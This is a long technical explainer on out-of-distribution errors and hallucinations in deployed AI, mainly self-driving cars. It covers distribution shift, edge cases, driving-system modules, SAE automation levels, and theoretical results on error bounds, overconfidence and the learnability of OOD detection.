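# Out-of-distribution errors and hallucinations in deployed AI systems, with the evidence from self-driving car crashes

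## Training data, deployment and what counts as an out-of-distribution error

An out-of-distribution error is a mistake that a machine-learning model makes because an input differs from the model's training data. The term comes from statistics, where a distribution describes how often each possible observation occurs. Training data covers only some of the situations in which a model will be used, and those situations keep changing after deployment. Writers on AI safety have blamed this mismatch for failures in image classifiers, chatbots and self-driving cars.

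A useful definition of "out-of-distribution error" has to exclude some errors, because almost any accident looks unusual when described in enough detail, and the unusual detail may have had nothing to do with the outcome.

### The training distribution and the world outside it

Supervised learning, a standard way to build perception software for cars, starts from examples. Each example pairs an input x (a camera image, say) with a correct answer y ("pedestrian"). Statisticians treat the pairs as independent draws from a probability distribution P, the training distribution. A penalty ℓ(f(x), y) scores the answer of the model f; in the simplest version it is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The aim is a model with a low expected penalty over P:

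R(P) = E_P[ ℓ(f(x), y) ]

Nobody can observe all of P, so engineers train the model to lower its average penalty on the examples they have, then estimate R(P) on others they held back from training.

In use, inputs and correct answers come from a distribution Q, which may differ from P, and R(Q) is what matters to a passenger. The held-back examples give a fair forecast of performance on the road if Q equals P. Any difference between the two is a distribution shift, which makes the forecast less reliable by an amount that depends on the shift. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) points out that no model can cope with a test distribution completely unlike the training distribution, so every claim of robustness assumes something about which shifts will occur.

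The inputs may change while the right answer for each input stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review from the University of York, gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The contrast and brightness differ, but the correct label for a pedestrian does not. Heavier rain than the designers expected has the same effect.

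The data can also shift in how common each class is. Suppose engineers collect training data in a suburb where one road user in two hundred is a cyclist, then launch in a city centre where one in ten is. Individual cyclists look much the same in both places. A model that learned to label unclear shapes as something other than a cyclist, because that was usually right in the suburb, will miss more cyclists in the city.

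The hardest change to handle is one in the correct answer for the same input. Most of the United States allows drivers to turn right at a red light after stopping, but New York City forbids it unless a sign allows it. A self-driving car trained elsewhere and moved to New York must therefore act differently on the same image of a junction, and more data from its original city does not help. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks this as the worst case for any learning system, since no method can withstand arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and answers. Engineers can sometimes fix the problem by adding an input, such as the car's location, which makes the rule for red lights stable again.

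### Sun and rain

A small example with invented numbers shows how much a shift can do without any novelty at all. A pedestrian detector errs on 1% of images in sun and on 20% in rain. Where 5% of driving takes place in rain, its overall error rate is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%.

In a city where 40% of driving takes place in rain, it is

0.60 × 1% + 0.40 × 20% = 8.6%.

The error rate has more than quadrupled, even though the detector is the same and every kind of image in the second city also appears in the first. This is a distribution shift without out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are inputs of a kind that the training distribution never or almost never produces.

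If the engineers had gathered all their data in a desert, the held-back examples would have shown an error rate of 1%, and the 20% error rate in rain would have appeared only after launch. The overall error rate in the rainy city might be 8.6% either way, but people could have forecast it from a weather table only if the engineers had already measured the detector in rain.

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) gives a method for splitting a drop in accuracy into three parts. One part comes from a larger share of cases that were hard but familiar, one from changes in the right answers, and one from cases that were rare or absent in training. In the paper's running example, a model that predicts employment from census data is 70% accurate in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% accurate in Maryland. The method constructs a "shared"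 distribution that gives most weight to inputs common in both places, and compares right answers only there. This restriction is unavoidable because the usual measure of a changed right answer is not well defined where the two sets of inputs do not overlap, as *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows.

Cai and colleagues' preferred formula, applied to the sun-and-rain example with 5% rain in training and 40% in use, gives a shared distribution with about 11% rain and an error rate of 3.05%. Of the total rise in error of 6.65 percentage points, it attributes 1.10 points to hard but familiar inputs, none to changed answers, and 5.55 points to inputs rare in training. The last figure looks odd, since one training image in twenty showed rain, and Cai and colleagues warn that the division between the two input terms can be somewhat arbitrary. The method separates changed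 inputs from changed answers fairly well, but it separates hard inputs from new ones rather poorly, even with labelled data from both training and use, and a crash investigator has only one event to work from.

### Unfamiliar inputs and the errors they cause

The boundary of a training distribution is vague in practice. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, illustrate this with CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. As they brightened the test images in steps, one image classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and then 37.9%. No step clearly marks where the photographs left the distribution, so any threshold is a choice. They argue that, strictly, only the training images are indisputably in distribution.

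Researchers use "out-of-distribution" (OOD) to mean several things. In *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal (2022) distinguish four types of OOD data and warn that progress on one can be mistaken for progress on all. According to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), most work on detecting OOD inputs concerns new classes, such as an animal for which the classifier has no label, rather than familiar classes under changed conditions. A self-driving car needs to handle both unfamiliar objects and familiar ones in unusual weather.

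Models answer many OOD inputs correctly, including most slightly brightened photographs, and get some familiar inputs wrong. An error on an unusual input therefore counts as an OOD error only if the difference from the training data caused it, meaning that the model would have answered correctly had the input resembled that data in the relevant respect.

Hodge and colleagues describe three traffic signs that they treat as out of distribution, relative either to the conditions a car was designed for or to what its model learned. The first, a Chinese sign, lies outside the design conditions because the car was developed for Europe. The second, a rare European sign, lies inside those conditions but appears in only a few training images. The third appears in the training data, but the model cannot recognise it because of the training settings the engineers chose. If the training data is the reference,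 the third sign is not out of distribution, and the error comes from how the model was fitted.

Engineers who work on self-driving cars more often use the term "edge case". Phil Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, however common it is in the world. Winter coats are an edge case for software trained on summer data. His team once tested an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction sites. An edge case can also be a new combination of familiar things. A person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign and a worker holding a stop sign on a pole both involve a person and a stop sign, but a car should move off after stopping for the first and stay stopped for the second.

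Koopman uses a lottery to explain the long tail, the many situations that are each rare but together common enough to matter. A sample of a million tickets will almost certainly contain no grand prize, so a model built from the sample has no basis for predicting one. Severe crashes are likewise rare per mile. But if ten thousand different rare situations each occur once in ten million miles, a fleet encounters one of them every thousand miles on average.

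Koopman then goes further than the evidence requires. He writes that, absent an equipment defect, a self-driving car that makes a mistake has "by definition" encountered an edge case. He expects objections but stands by the statement. It has merit as a rule for engineers, because it stops a company from dismissing an incident as a freak event. But it doesn't explain mistakes, since no mistake could ever count against it. It also doesn't account for the misclassified familiar images that Guérin and colleagues describe, and it classes bad rules and missing requirements as training-data problems by definition. An advantage of the narrower, causal definition is that investigators can find that a given mistake doesn't meet it.

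### How a driving system works

Finding the cause of a driving error requires knowing which part of the system failed. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical system as a chain of modules. The car senses its surroundings with cameras, radar, and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Localisation software combines these measurements with a map to work out where the car is. Perception software then detects and classifies objects and estimates their positions and speeds. It also tracks them, linking detections from one moment to the next so that repeated sightings of a cyclist are treated as one moving cyclist. Prediction software forecasts where each road user will go over the next several seconds, planning software chooses a path, and control software turns the path into steering, throttle and braking.

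Errors in one module affect the modules after it. If the perception module labels a cyclist as a signpost, the prediction module will predict that the object stays still, and a planner that works correctly may route the car through the space the cyclist is about to occupy. Each learned module also has its own training distribution, and there is often hand-written code between the modules.

Newer systems blur these divisions. In an end-to-end design, engineers train the whole chain together, from sensor data to driving path. Waymo, which has described more driverless miles in detail than any other company, places its own system somewhere in between. In Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one component fuses camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions, while a vision-language model, trained with the help of Google's Gemini, interprets rare scenes. In the company's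 example, a vehicle is burning beside the lane, and the vision-language model can signal that the car should turn round even though the lane is physically clear. A decoder predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's own path. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that a separate onboard layer checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. An outside article, Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, rejects the common view that Waymo's software is mainly a set of hand-written rules.

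The company illustrates how the language component handles a rare scene but gives no error rate, so this evidence doesn't establish how well it performs on such scenes. The component also makes an out-of-distribution error harder to define. A burning lorry may be absent from the driving data but common in the text and images used to train Gemini, so even the system's makers would find it hard to describe the training distribution of the whole system.

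Responsibility for driving depends on the level of automation. The standards body SAE International, in SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), sets six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), explains them in plain terms in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025):

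| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Drives, fully engaged |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Supervises, fully engaged |
| 3 | Drives in some circumstances | Takes over on request |
| 4 | Drives within a limited domain | Rides as a passenger there |
| 5 | Drives everywhere | Rides as a passenger |

Level 2 is driver assistance, which carmakers have already installed on millions of vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems, and a robotaxi is normally Level 4. The level depends on the feature in use and the role its designers assigned, regardless of what people actually do. SAE notes that a driver who ignores the road while cruise control is running is still the driver. Poor supervision is therefore a possible cause of a Level 2 crash, separate from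 any software error.

The operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a system is supposed to work. The system's designers define it in advance, whereas the training distribution depends on what data they managed to collect. A car can be well inside its design domain and still meet something far from its training data, as with the rare European sign. A car outside the domain may also be in familiar conditions, since the training data may include roads on which the company chose not to operate.

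### Attributing an error

Several other failures can look like OOD errors to a bystander. Ambulances are rare on the road, but a model that misses one after training on thousands of ambulance images has failed on a case it was trained for. A camera facing a low sun may record only a white patch where a pedestrian stands, and no training data could restore the missing information. A dirty or damaged lens is a mixed case, because the blurred image may itself be of an unfamiliar kind. The perception system may detect a parked van correctly while a hand-written rule sets a passing gap too narrow for an opening door. A car designed to stop whenever its software cannot resolve a scene is working as designed even if it blocks a fire station exit, when nobody wrote a requirement to keep such exits clear.

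Four questions sort these cases, and they apply to every crash discussed later:

1. Was the input unlike the training data?
2. Did that difference cause the error?
3. Does another explanation fit the facts as well?
4. Is the training data known at all?

A crash is a well-supported OOD error if the answers to the first, second and fourth questions are yes and the answer to the third is no. Commentators most often skip the second question. The best way to answer it is an experiment that changes only the unfamiliar feature, such as making the bright yellow coat grey, and checks whether the system then detects the person wearing it. This is seldom possible on public roads, so investigators rely on the vehicle's logs and what the developer tells them.

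The answer to the fourth question limits how well the others can be answered. Without the training data, or at least a credible description of it, an outsider can only infer that a scene was unlike the training data from how odd it looks to a person, and what looks odd to a person can differ from what is unusual for a model. Public records are of limited help. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes, but it lets them claim confidentiality for the crash narrative and for whether the car was inside its operational design domain. An outsider would want both before trying to answer the first question.

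### Language models and the two kinds of hallucination

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Training lowers the average penalty over an enormous body of text. In the terms already described, x is the passage so far and the correct answer y is the next token in the text. Developers then adjust the model with a smaller set of worked examples and with ratings of its replies, so that it answers questions and follows instructions instead of only continuing a document.

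In this setting a hallucination is a plausible statement that is false or unsupported, such as an invented court case with a convincing citation. Some writers on computer vision also use the word when a perception system detects an object that is not there, but "false detection" is a better term for that error. A false detection can lead to phantom braking, in which a vehicle brakes hard when an observer can find no hazard. A bad prediction about a real car can cause the same hard braking.

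In both uses, "hallucination" describes an output, while "out of distribution" describes how an input relates to the training data. A language model can give a false answer to an ordinary question, and a detector can report an object that isn't there on a road its developers have filmed many times. Evidence is therefore needed to show whether hallucinations and false detections come from unfamiliar inputs.

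In 2023, Missy Cummings argued in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that driving software and large language models work on the same principles. Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot with a doctorate in the design of joint human-automated systems, had served as senior safety adviser at NHTSA. She wrote that language models guess the next word and driving software guesses the next steering input, both by statistical reasoning and without understanding the situation. In her account, neural networks may do well in common settings but struggle "when the world does not match their training data", and she expected the same of language models and other generative AI. She added that the underlying models cannot assess whether their own estimates are good enough.

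Statistical guessing alone doesn't predict any particular failure, because systems that work very well also guess statistically. The argument therefore depends on a mismatch with the training data, which some of her own examples leave unproven. In one, a robotaxi stopped in mid-turn after wrongly forecasting an oncoming car's path, which is hardly an unusual situation. Interviewed for Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), she instead emphasized that language models are unpredictable and can answer the same question differently each time. In chatbots, much of that variation comes from a deliberate random draw among likely next tokens, which is a separate matter from unfamiliar data.

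Her 2023 claim is still worth testing because it makes specific predictions. If it is right, both kinds of system should err mostly on inputs that their training data lacked, and should give little reliable warning when they reach such inputs. Frequent failures on ordinary questions and roads, or failures caused by a rule or a sensor, would count against it.

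## What can be proved about errors outside the training data

Whether a model can reliably warn of unfamiliar inputs, which Cummings doubted, is partly a mathematical question. Before a launch in a new city, an engineer may have labelled training examples and many unlabelled recordings from that city. Theorists have shown that, without further assumptions, one can usually conclude very little from these data about errors in use. They have also identified assumptions that would allow stronger conclusions, and one can then ask whether those assumptions hold on a road.

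### An upper limit on the error in use

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on how badly a model trained under one distribution can do under another. They consider models that sort inputs into two classes. Write R_P(f) for the error rate of model f under the training distribution P, and R_Q(f) for its error rate under the distribution Q met in use. Then, for every model f in a chosen family H,

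R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + ½ D(P, Q) + λ

Engineers can estimate R_P(f) from held-back examples. D(P, Q) is a distance between the two input distributions. To compute it, take any two models f and g from the family and compare how often they disagree under P and under Q. D is twice the largest gap that any pair produces:

D(P, Q) = 2 · sup over f, g in H of | Pr_P[f(x) ≠ g(x)] − Pr_Q[f(x) ≠ g(x)] |

The remaining term, λ, is the lowest combined error that a single model in the family can reach on both distributions:

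λ = min over h in H of [ R_P(h) + R_Q(h) ]

To prove the bound, let h* be the model that attains λ. Whenever f errs in use, either h* also errs or the two disagree, so R_Q(f) is at most R_Q(h*) plus their rate of disagreement under Q. By the definition of D, that rate is at most ½D higher than their rate of disagreement under P. They can disagree only when one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement under P is at most R_P(f) + R_P(h*). Adding these inequalities gives the bound.

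Unlabelled recordings are enough to estimate the distance D. An engineer marks each training input 0 and each deployment input 1, then trains a classifier to tell them apart. Strictly, the classifier must be one that marks the inputs on which two models in H disagree. D ranges from 0, when the best such classifier does no better than guessing, to 2, when it separates the two sets perfectly. Finding the best classifier is computationally intractable for most families, so Ben-David and colleagues use approximations.

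Estimating D from a finite sample adds another term to the bound. With m unlabelled inputs from each distribution and a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ, it is

4 √( (2d log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m )

where d is the VC dimension of the family, the size of the largest set of inputs that its models can split into two classes in every possible way. Take d = 1,000, which is tiny for a modern network, with a million images from each city and δ = 0.05. The extra term is then 0.68, or 68 percentage points of error, which leaves almost nothing of the guarantee.

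The bound can be loose even with unlimited data. In the sun-and-rain example, the share of driving in rain rises from 5% to 40%. If sunny images are alike in both cities, and rainy ones are too, then ½D is at most 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35, and it reaches that value if two models in the family disagree on every rainy image and on no sunny one. The upper limit on the detector's error rate is then 1.95% + 35% + λ, which is about 37% even if λ is zero, while its real error rate is 8.6%.

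λ is a different kind of difficulty, because it contains R_Q(h), the error rate of a model in use, and nobody can compute that without the right answers in use. Consider again the rule on turning right at a red light. Suppose every image shows a car stopped at a red light, and the correct answer to "may it turn?" is always yes in the training city and always no in New York. The images themselves could be indistinguishable, so D = 0. But any model that is right on some share of the images in one city is wrong on the same share in the other, so λ = 1. A model with no errors in training would be wrong every time in New York, and no quantity of unlabelled New York images would reveal it.

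Ben-David and colleagues treat a small λ as normal, since people mostly agree on what counts as spam or a pedestrian. That seems reasonable for perception, but less so for traffic rules and local driving habits.

A large D also doesn't imply a large error, because the bound gives only an upper limit. D depends on the pair of models most affected by the change, and the model installed in the car may be unaffected. A large distance between two cities is therefore a reason to test, but it cannot establish that any particular error was out of distribution.

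### The same data with different right answers

The difficulty with λ is general. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) considers an engineer who knows the entire training distribution, including the right answers, and the entire distribution of inputs in use, which is far more than any real engineer knows. The paper proves that even this engineer can work out the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier in use only if the engineer's assumptions leave exactly one possible relation between those inputs and their right answers.

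Suppose two relations, A and B, are both consistent with everything the engineer has observed. One can build a classifier that, on every input where A and B differ, gives an answer that is less likely under A than under B. This classifier makes more errors if A is true than if B is true. Because the observations are the same in both cases, any estimate of its error rate must be the same too, and so must be wrong in at least one of them.

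The relations need not be contrived. Suppose a crude classifier labels every tall shape a pedestrian and every short shape something else. The training data, invented here, contains 1,000 shapes:

| | Tall | Short |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 180 | 20 |
| Other objects | 80 | 720 |

The classifier gets 100 of these wrong, an error rate of 10%. In unlabelled recordings from a new city, half of all shapes are tall, up from 26%.

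The recordings are consistent with three possibilities, each with a different error rate. The new city may have more pedestrians, who look the same as before. Then half of all shapes are pedestrians, and the error rate is still 10%. Or the city may have more tall things of both kinds, so that a tall shape is a pedestrian as often as before, 180 times in 260. Then the classifier errs on 80/260 of the tall shapes and 20/740 of the short ones, and its error rate is 16.7%. Finally, all the tall shapes may be advertising pillars, in which case the error rate is at least 50%.

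Garg and colleagues use bell curves to work through the contrast between the first two stories, and claim that every classifier has a different error rate in each. This claim is too strong, and results from a sign error in their derivation. If two classes are equally common in training, a classifier that divides them at the midpoint has the same error rate in both stories. The general result still holds, because it needs only one classifier for which the rates differ.

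An engineer can estimate a model's error in use from labelled training examples by assuming one of two kinds of change in the data. Under covariate shift, inputs change in frequency but the right answer for each stays the same. The engineer weights each example by Q(x)/P(x), which is how many times more common its input is in use than in training, and averages the errors. Under label shift, the classes change in frequency but the inputs within each class look the same. The weight is then Q(y)/P(y), and the engineer can estimate the new class frequencies from unlabelled inputs.

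Weighting the training examples corrects well for covariate shift when the training data includes both sun and rain. It fails for out-of-distribution inputs, because it requires every kind of input the system meets in use to also occur in training. If the training data contains no rain, there are no rainy examples to weight.

Garg and colleagues nevertheless offer a practical estimator. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of held-back training data below it equals the model's error rate on that data. It then predicts that the error rate in use will equal the share of new inputs below the same threshold. In their tests, it was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods across many kinds of shift. They acknowledge that, by their own theorem, it must fail on some other shifts. It would fail on the red-light example because identical images produce identical confidence, so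 it would predict no change in the error rate.

Labeled images from the new city remove the problem. With 1,000 randomly chosen images and their correct labels, an engineer can usually estimate the overall error rate to within about three percentage points, however much the city differs from the training data. But this helps little with rare scenes, because a random sample of 1,000 images will probably contain no example of a scene that occurs once in a million images.

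### High confidence far from the training data

An engineer might hope that a model's own confidence would fall on strange inputs. A typical classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and converts the scores into confidences with the softmax function. For class k among K classes,

confidence in k = e^(f_k) / ( e^(f_1) + … + e^(f_K) )

Suppose there are two classes, and that as an input moves away from the training data the logits grow as 2a and a, where a measures the distance. Confidence in the leading class is then

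e^(2a) / ( e^(2a) + e^a ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a))

The model's confidence is 0.73 at a = 1, 0.993 at a = 5, and 0.99995 at a = 10. It rises because softmax depends on the difference between logits, which grows with distance here, even though there is no added evidence about the distant input.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that ReLU networks, a common type, normally become highly confident on inputs far from the training data. A ReLU is a unit that passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of these units divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions with flat sides, and within each region the score, or logit, for each class is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If an input moves outward from the origin in a straight line, it eventually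 enters a region that it never leaves. From there each logit changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the logit with the highest rate and the others grows without limit, and the network's confidence in that class tends to 1.

The theorem covers networks with fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, average or max pooling, and ReLU or leaky ReLU units, if the output layer is linear. It also requires that, within each region, no two classes have logits with exactly the same linear part. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition for a normally trained network. The conclusion holds for almost every direction, but only if inputs can grow without limit.

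Real images do not meet that last requirement because their pixel values lie between fixed limits. Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem therefore doesn't directly apply to images, although the same technique can in principle produce high-confidence inputs within the limits. The theorem also doesn't cover networks built on attention, such as current language models, because their outputs are not piecewise linear.

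Adjusting the confidence afterwards doesn't solve the problem where the theorem applies. A standard adjustment divides all logits by a constant called the temperature. With a temperature of 10, the input at a = 10 gets a confidence of 0.73, but the input at a = 100 gets 0.99995. Having the system refuse to answer when its confidence is low doesn't solve the problem either, because its confidence on these inputs is high.

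Whether a classifier is highly confident far from its training data depends on how engineers build it. In a radial basis function network, each training example adds an amount to the logits that shrinks with distance. Far from all the examples, every logit is therefore close to zero, and each of K classes receives a confidence of about 1/K. Hein and colleagues also trained ReLU networks to spread their confidence evenly over the classes on noise images, which lowered confidence on some other unfamiliar images too.

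### Whether a detector can be learned

Engineers can also add a separate OOD detector, which flags strange inputs before the classifier's answer is used. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, asked when training on familiar examples alone can produce a good one. In their setting, an algorithm receives n labelled examples from a familiar distribution with K classes. At test time a share α of inputs comes from an unfamiliar distribution of new classes, and the system must either name the right familiar class or flag the input. R(h) is the average penalty of detector h on this mixture. It combines the penalty on familiar inputs, R_in(h), with the penalty on unfamiliar ones, R_out(h):

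R(h) = (1 − α) R_in(h) + α R_out(h)

Detection is learnable, for a given collection of familiar and unfamiliar pairs and a given family H of detectors, if a single algorithm works for all the pairs. Writing A(S) for the detector that the algorithm produces from training sample S, this requires

E[ R(A(S)) ] − inf over h in H of R(h) ≤ ε(n) for every pair

where ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows. The algorithm need not be perfect, but it must approach the best detector in the family, whatever the unfamiliar inputs turn out to be.

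Fang and colleagues found a condition without which this is impossible. For every pair and every α from 0 up to but not including 1,

inf R(h) = (1 − α) inf R_in(h) + α inf R_out(h)

The family must contain detectors that come arbitrarily close to the best possible result on familiar inputs and, at the same time, to the best possible result on unfamiliar ones, with no trade-off between the two. The condition is strict because the training examples contain no information about α or the unfamiliar inputs that an algorithm could use to strike a balance.

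The condition fails when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. Suppose there is one familiar class, and a fifth of familiar inputs and a fifth of unfamiliar inputs come from the same set of images, with the same frequencies. A detector that accepts everything makes no errors on familiar inputs, and one that flags everything makes none on unfamiliar inputs, so the right-hand side is zero. But with α = ½, every detector is wrong on half of the inputs from the shared set, so the left-hand side is at least 10%. Fang and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can learn detection over all possible pairs if the family contains detectors that differ in which inputs they flag.

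Even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, detection remains unlearnable in the general case when the family of detectors has a finite VC dimension, some detector in it accepts infinitely many inputs, and for every input some detector would flag it. A finite VC dimension makes ordinary classification learnable, but it hinders detection because a family of limited flexibility can't fit a boundary around every possible set of familiar inputs while keeping out the unfamiliar ones in the gaps. Fang and colleagues prove similar results for AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random familiar input above a random unfamiliar one.

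They also find cases where learning is possible. For fully connected networks of sufficient size, when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, detection is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, since there are only about 10^7398 different colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, but without further assumptions the number of examples needed in the worst case could be comparably large. With a suitable family and a bounded input space, detection is also learnable when unfamiliar inputs lie at least some fixed distance from familiar ones. They say it is an open question when detection is feasible for unfamiliar inputs that closely resemble familiar ones, and advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

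Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, argue that part of this pessimism comes from how learnability is defined. Fang and colleagues require uniform learnability, in which a number of examples fixed in advance is enough for every pair in the collection. Under non-uniform learnability, the algorithm must still stop and deliver a good detector with high probability, but it may need more examples for some familiar distributions than for others.

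| Assumption about the inputs | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap | No | No |
| A gap of known size τ separates them | Yes | If the familiar region has a known maximum width |
| No overlap, and one of the two densities is smooth to a known degree | Yes | If the familiar region has a known maximum width |
| No overlap, and the familiar region is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
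| No overlap, and the familiar region is convex with a continuous distribution | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

The method for the second row draws a ball of radius τ around each training example, accepts any input inside a ball and flags the rest. No unfamiliar input can be inside a ball, so the method never misses one. It raises false alarms on familiar inputs that no ball yet covers, but an engineer can count those using familiar data alone and collect more examples until they are rare enough. No fixed number of examples is enough in general, because familiar inputs might form any number of widely separated clusters, and each cluster needs its own examples.

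Convexity means that the straight line between any two familiar inputs stays within the familiar region, so a detector can accept everything inside the smallest convex shape around its training examples. This can still fail in two dimensions if nearly all familiar inputs lie exactly on the edge of a disc. A polygon drawn through any finite number of them touches the edge only at its corners, so almost every new familiar input falls outside it. A continuous distribution rules this out because it places no probability on the edge.

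Garov and Chaudhuri also strengthen the negative result when the only assumption is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap. If α is the fraction of inputs that are unfamiliar, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) for every such pair of distributions. When one input in ten is unfamiliar, that limit is 9%, hardly better than the 10% error of a detector that accepts everything. They also disprove Fang and colleagues' earlier conjecture that a finite VC dimension would be enough for learning whenever the family of detectors contains a perfect one. In their counterexample, each detector accepts every number between 0 and 1 except one. The unfamiliar inputs all equal the excluded number, and no finite set of training examples is enough to identify it.

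Their positive results also depend on prior knowledge of inputs that nobody has collected. An engineer who uses the ball method must know τ, the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, before seeing any unfamiliar ones. The method can also require an enormous number of balls. Filling a cube ten gaps wide takes on the order of 10^k balls in k dimensions, and even a small colour image has thousands of dimensions. Practical cases may be much easier, because real images vary in far fewer ways than their pixels allow and many detectors measure distance between a network's internal features instead of between pixels. Garov and Chaudhuri plausibly suggest that existing detectors succeed on benchmarks because benchmark data has such helpful properties, but they leave this question to later work.

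### Why a perfect density model can miss odd inputs

A different approach is to model the distribution of the training data and flag any input with a low probability density. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that this method can be unreliable even with a perfect model, because an input's density depends on how the data is represented as well as on how often such inputs occur.

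Density is probability per unit of volume, so stretching part of a scale lowers the density there without changing any event. If f is an invertible, smooth change of description with Jacobian determinant J, the factor by which f locally expands volume, then

new density at f(x) = old density at x / |J(x)|

Suppose an engineer replaces each sensor reading with its percentile among all familiar readings. The percentile contains the same information as the reading, but percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Every percentile therefore has density 1, so no density threshold can separate an odd reading from an ordinary one.

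Le Lan and Dinh prove a much stronger version. They take any familiar distribution whose density is positive throughout a convex region, and almost any continuous, positive score for its points. Some invertible change of description then makes the density at each point equal its score, so ranking inputs by density can put them in any order from ordinary to odd. In two or more dimensions, a change of description can even swap the densities of an ordinary point and an odd one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

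Their pixel example needs no elaborate transformation. Most pixels in an image are shades of black, spread over a cube of colour values ten units wide. About one in a thousand is white, within a cube one unit wide. A person would pick out the white pixels as odd, but the black ones are a thousand times as common and spread over a thousand times the volume, so the two have the same density. A density threshold flags only a particular dark grey, the colour of one pixel in ten thousand. Flagging the grey is reasonable, but the threshold should also flag the white pixels.

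Some researchers use a variant called a typicality test, which flags inputs whose log-density is far above or below the average. The idea comes from high-dimensional bell curves, where density is highest at the centre but almost no samples fall near it. This test also fails on Le Lan and Dinh's constructions.

Le Lan and Dinh accept that camera images are rarely described in a way designed to hide anomalies, but note that camera tuning, high-dynamic-range processing and downsampling all change the description, and nobody chose them with anomaly detection in mind. They propose using the ratio of two densities, one for familiar inputs and one for a background distribution representing anomalies. The factor J cancels in the ratio, so the result no longer depends on the description, but somebody has to guess what anomalies look like to choose the background distribution.

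*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) reaches a related conclusion. As Le Lan and Dinh summarise it, no test can separate a given source from an unspecified outlier source better than chance. For example, a detector that flags 5% of familiar inputs accepts the other 95%, so it will never flag an unfamiliar source that produces only inputs resembling the ones it accepts.

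The two papers disagree about why density models fail in practice. Le Lan and Dinh assume that the familiar distribution gives every possible input some density. Zhang and colleagues assume that familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, and blame imperfect models. According to Fang and colleagues, Zhang's group argues that even very small errors in estimating the density can make detection fail.

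An OOD input can be defined as one that the training distribution never or almost never produces, and the difference between "never" and "almost never" matters. A perfect density model gives an input that never occurs a density of zero under any smooth description, and so flags it. The argument about descriptions therefore applies only to inputs that almost never occur, such as the rare European traffic sign. Inputs that never occur can still be missed in practice because real density models are imperfect.

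### What the proofs leave open about road scenes

None of these theorems uses data from roads. The impossibility theorems prove that every method fails somewhere in a large set of imaginable cases. They do not give a failure rate for fallen trees or overturned lorries, and a detector could flag nearly all of them without contradicting any of the proofs. The positive results are just as hard to apply, because these papers do not give values of λ, the gap τ or the smoothness of the densities for traffic. For some scenes the gap in a camera image may be close to zero, as with a life-size photograph of a pedestrian on the side of a van.

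The theorems mostly treat each input as a separate draw, but a car receives a continuous sequence from several sensors. Lidar would show that the pedestrian pictured on the van is flat, and a second later the figure would still be moving with the van. This extra evidence changes which inputs overlap.

A self-driving car can check some of its outputs without a human labeller. Its prediction module forecasts where a cyclist will be in three seconds, and three seconds later the car can usually measure where the cyclist went. Garg and colleagues' result concerns unlabelled deployment data, so it is less of an obstacle for predicting motion than for recognising objects. Tracking errors would still make some of these automatic labels wrong, perhaps most often in unusual scenes.

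The theorems are about how often a model makes errors, and a guarantee about average error would not distinguish harmless errors from those that cause crashes. Software that mistakes a mattress on the road for a crate may still steer round it. A model with a very low error rate over all images could make its few errors on children stepping out between parked cars.

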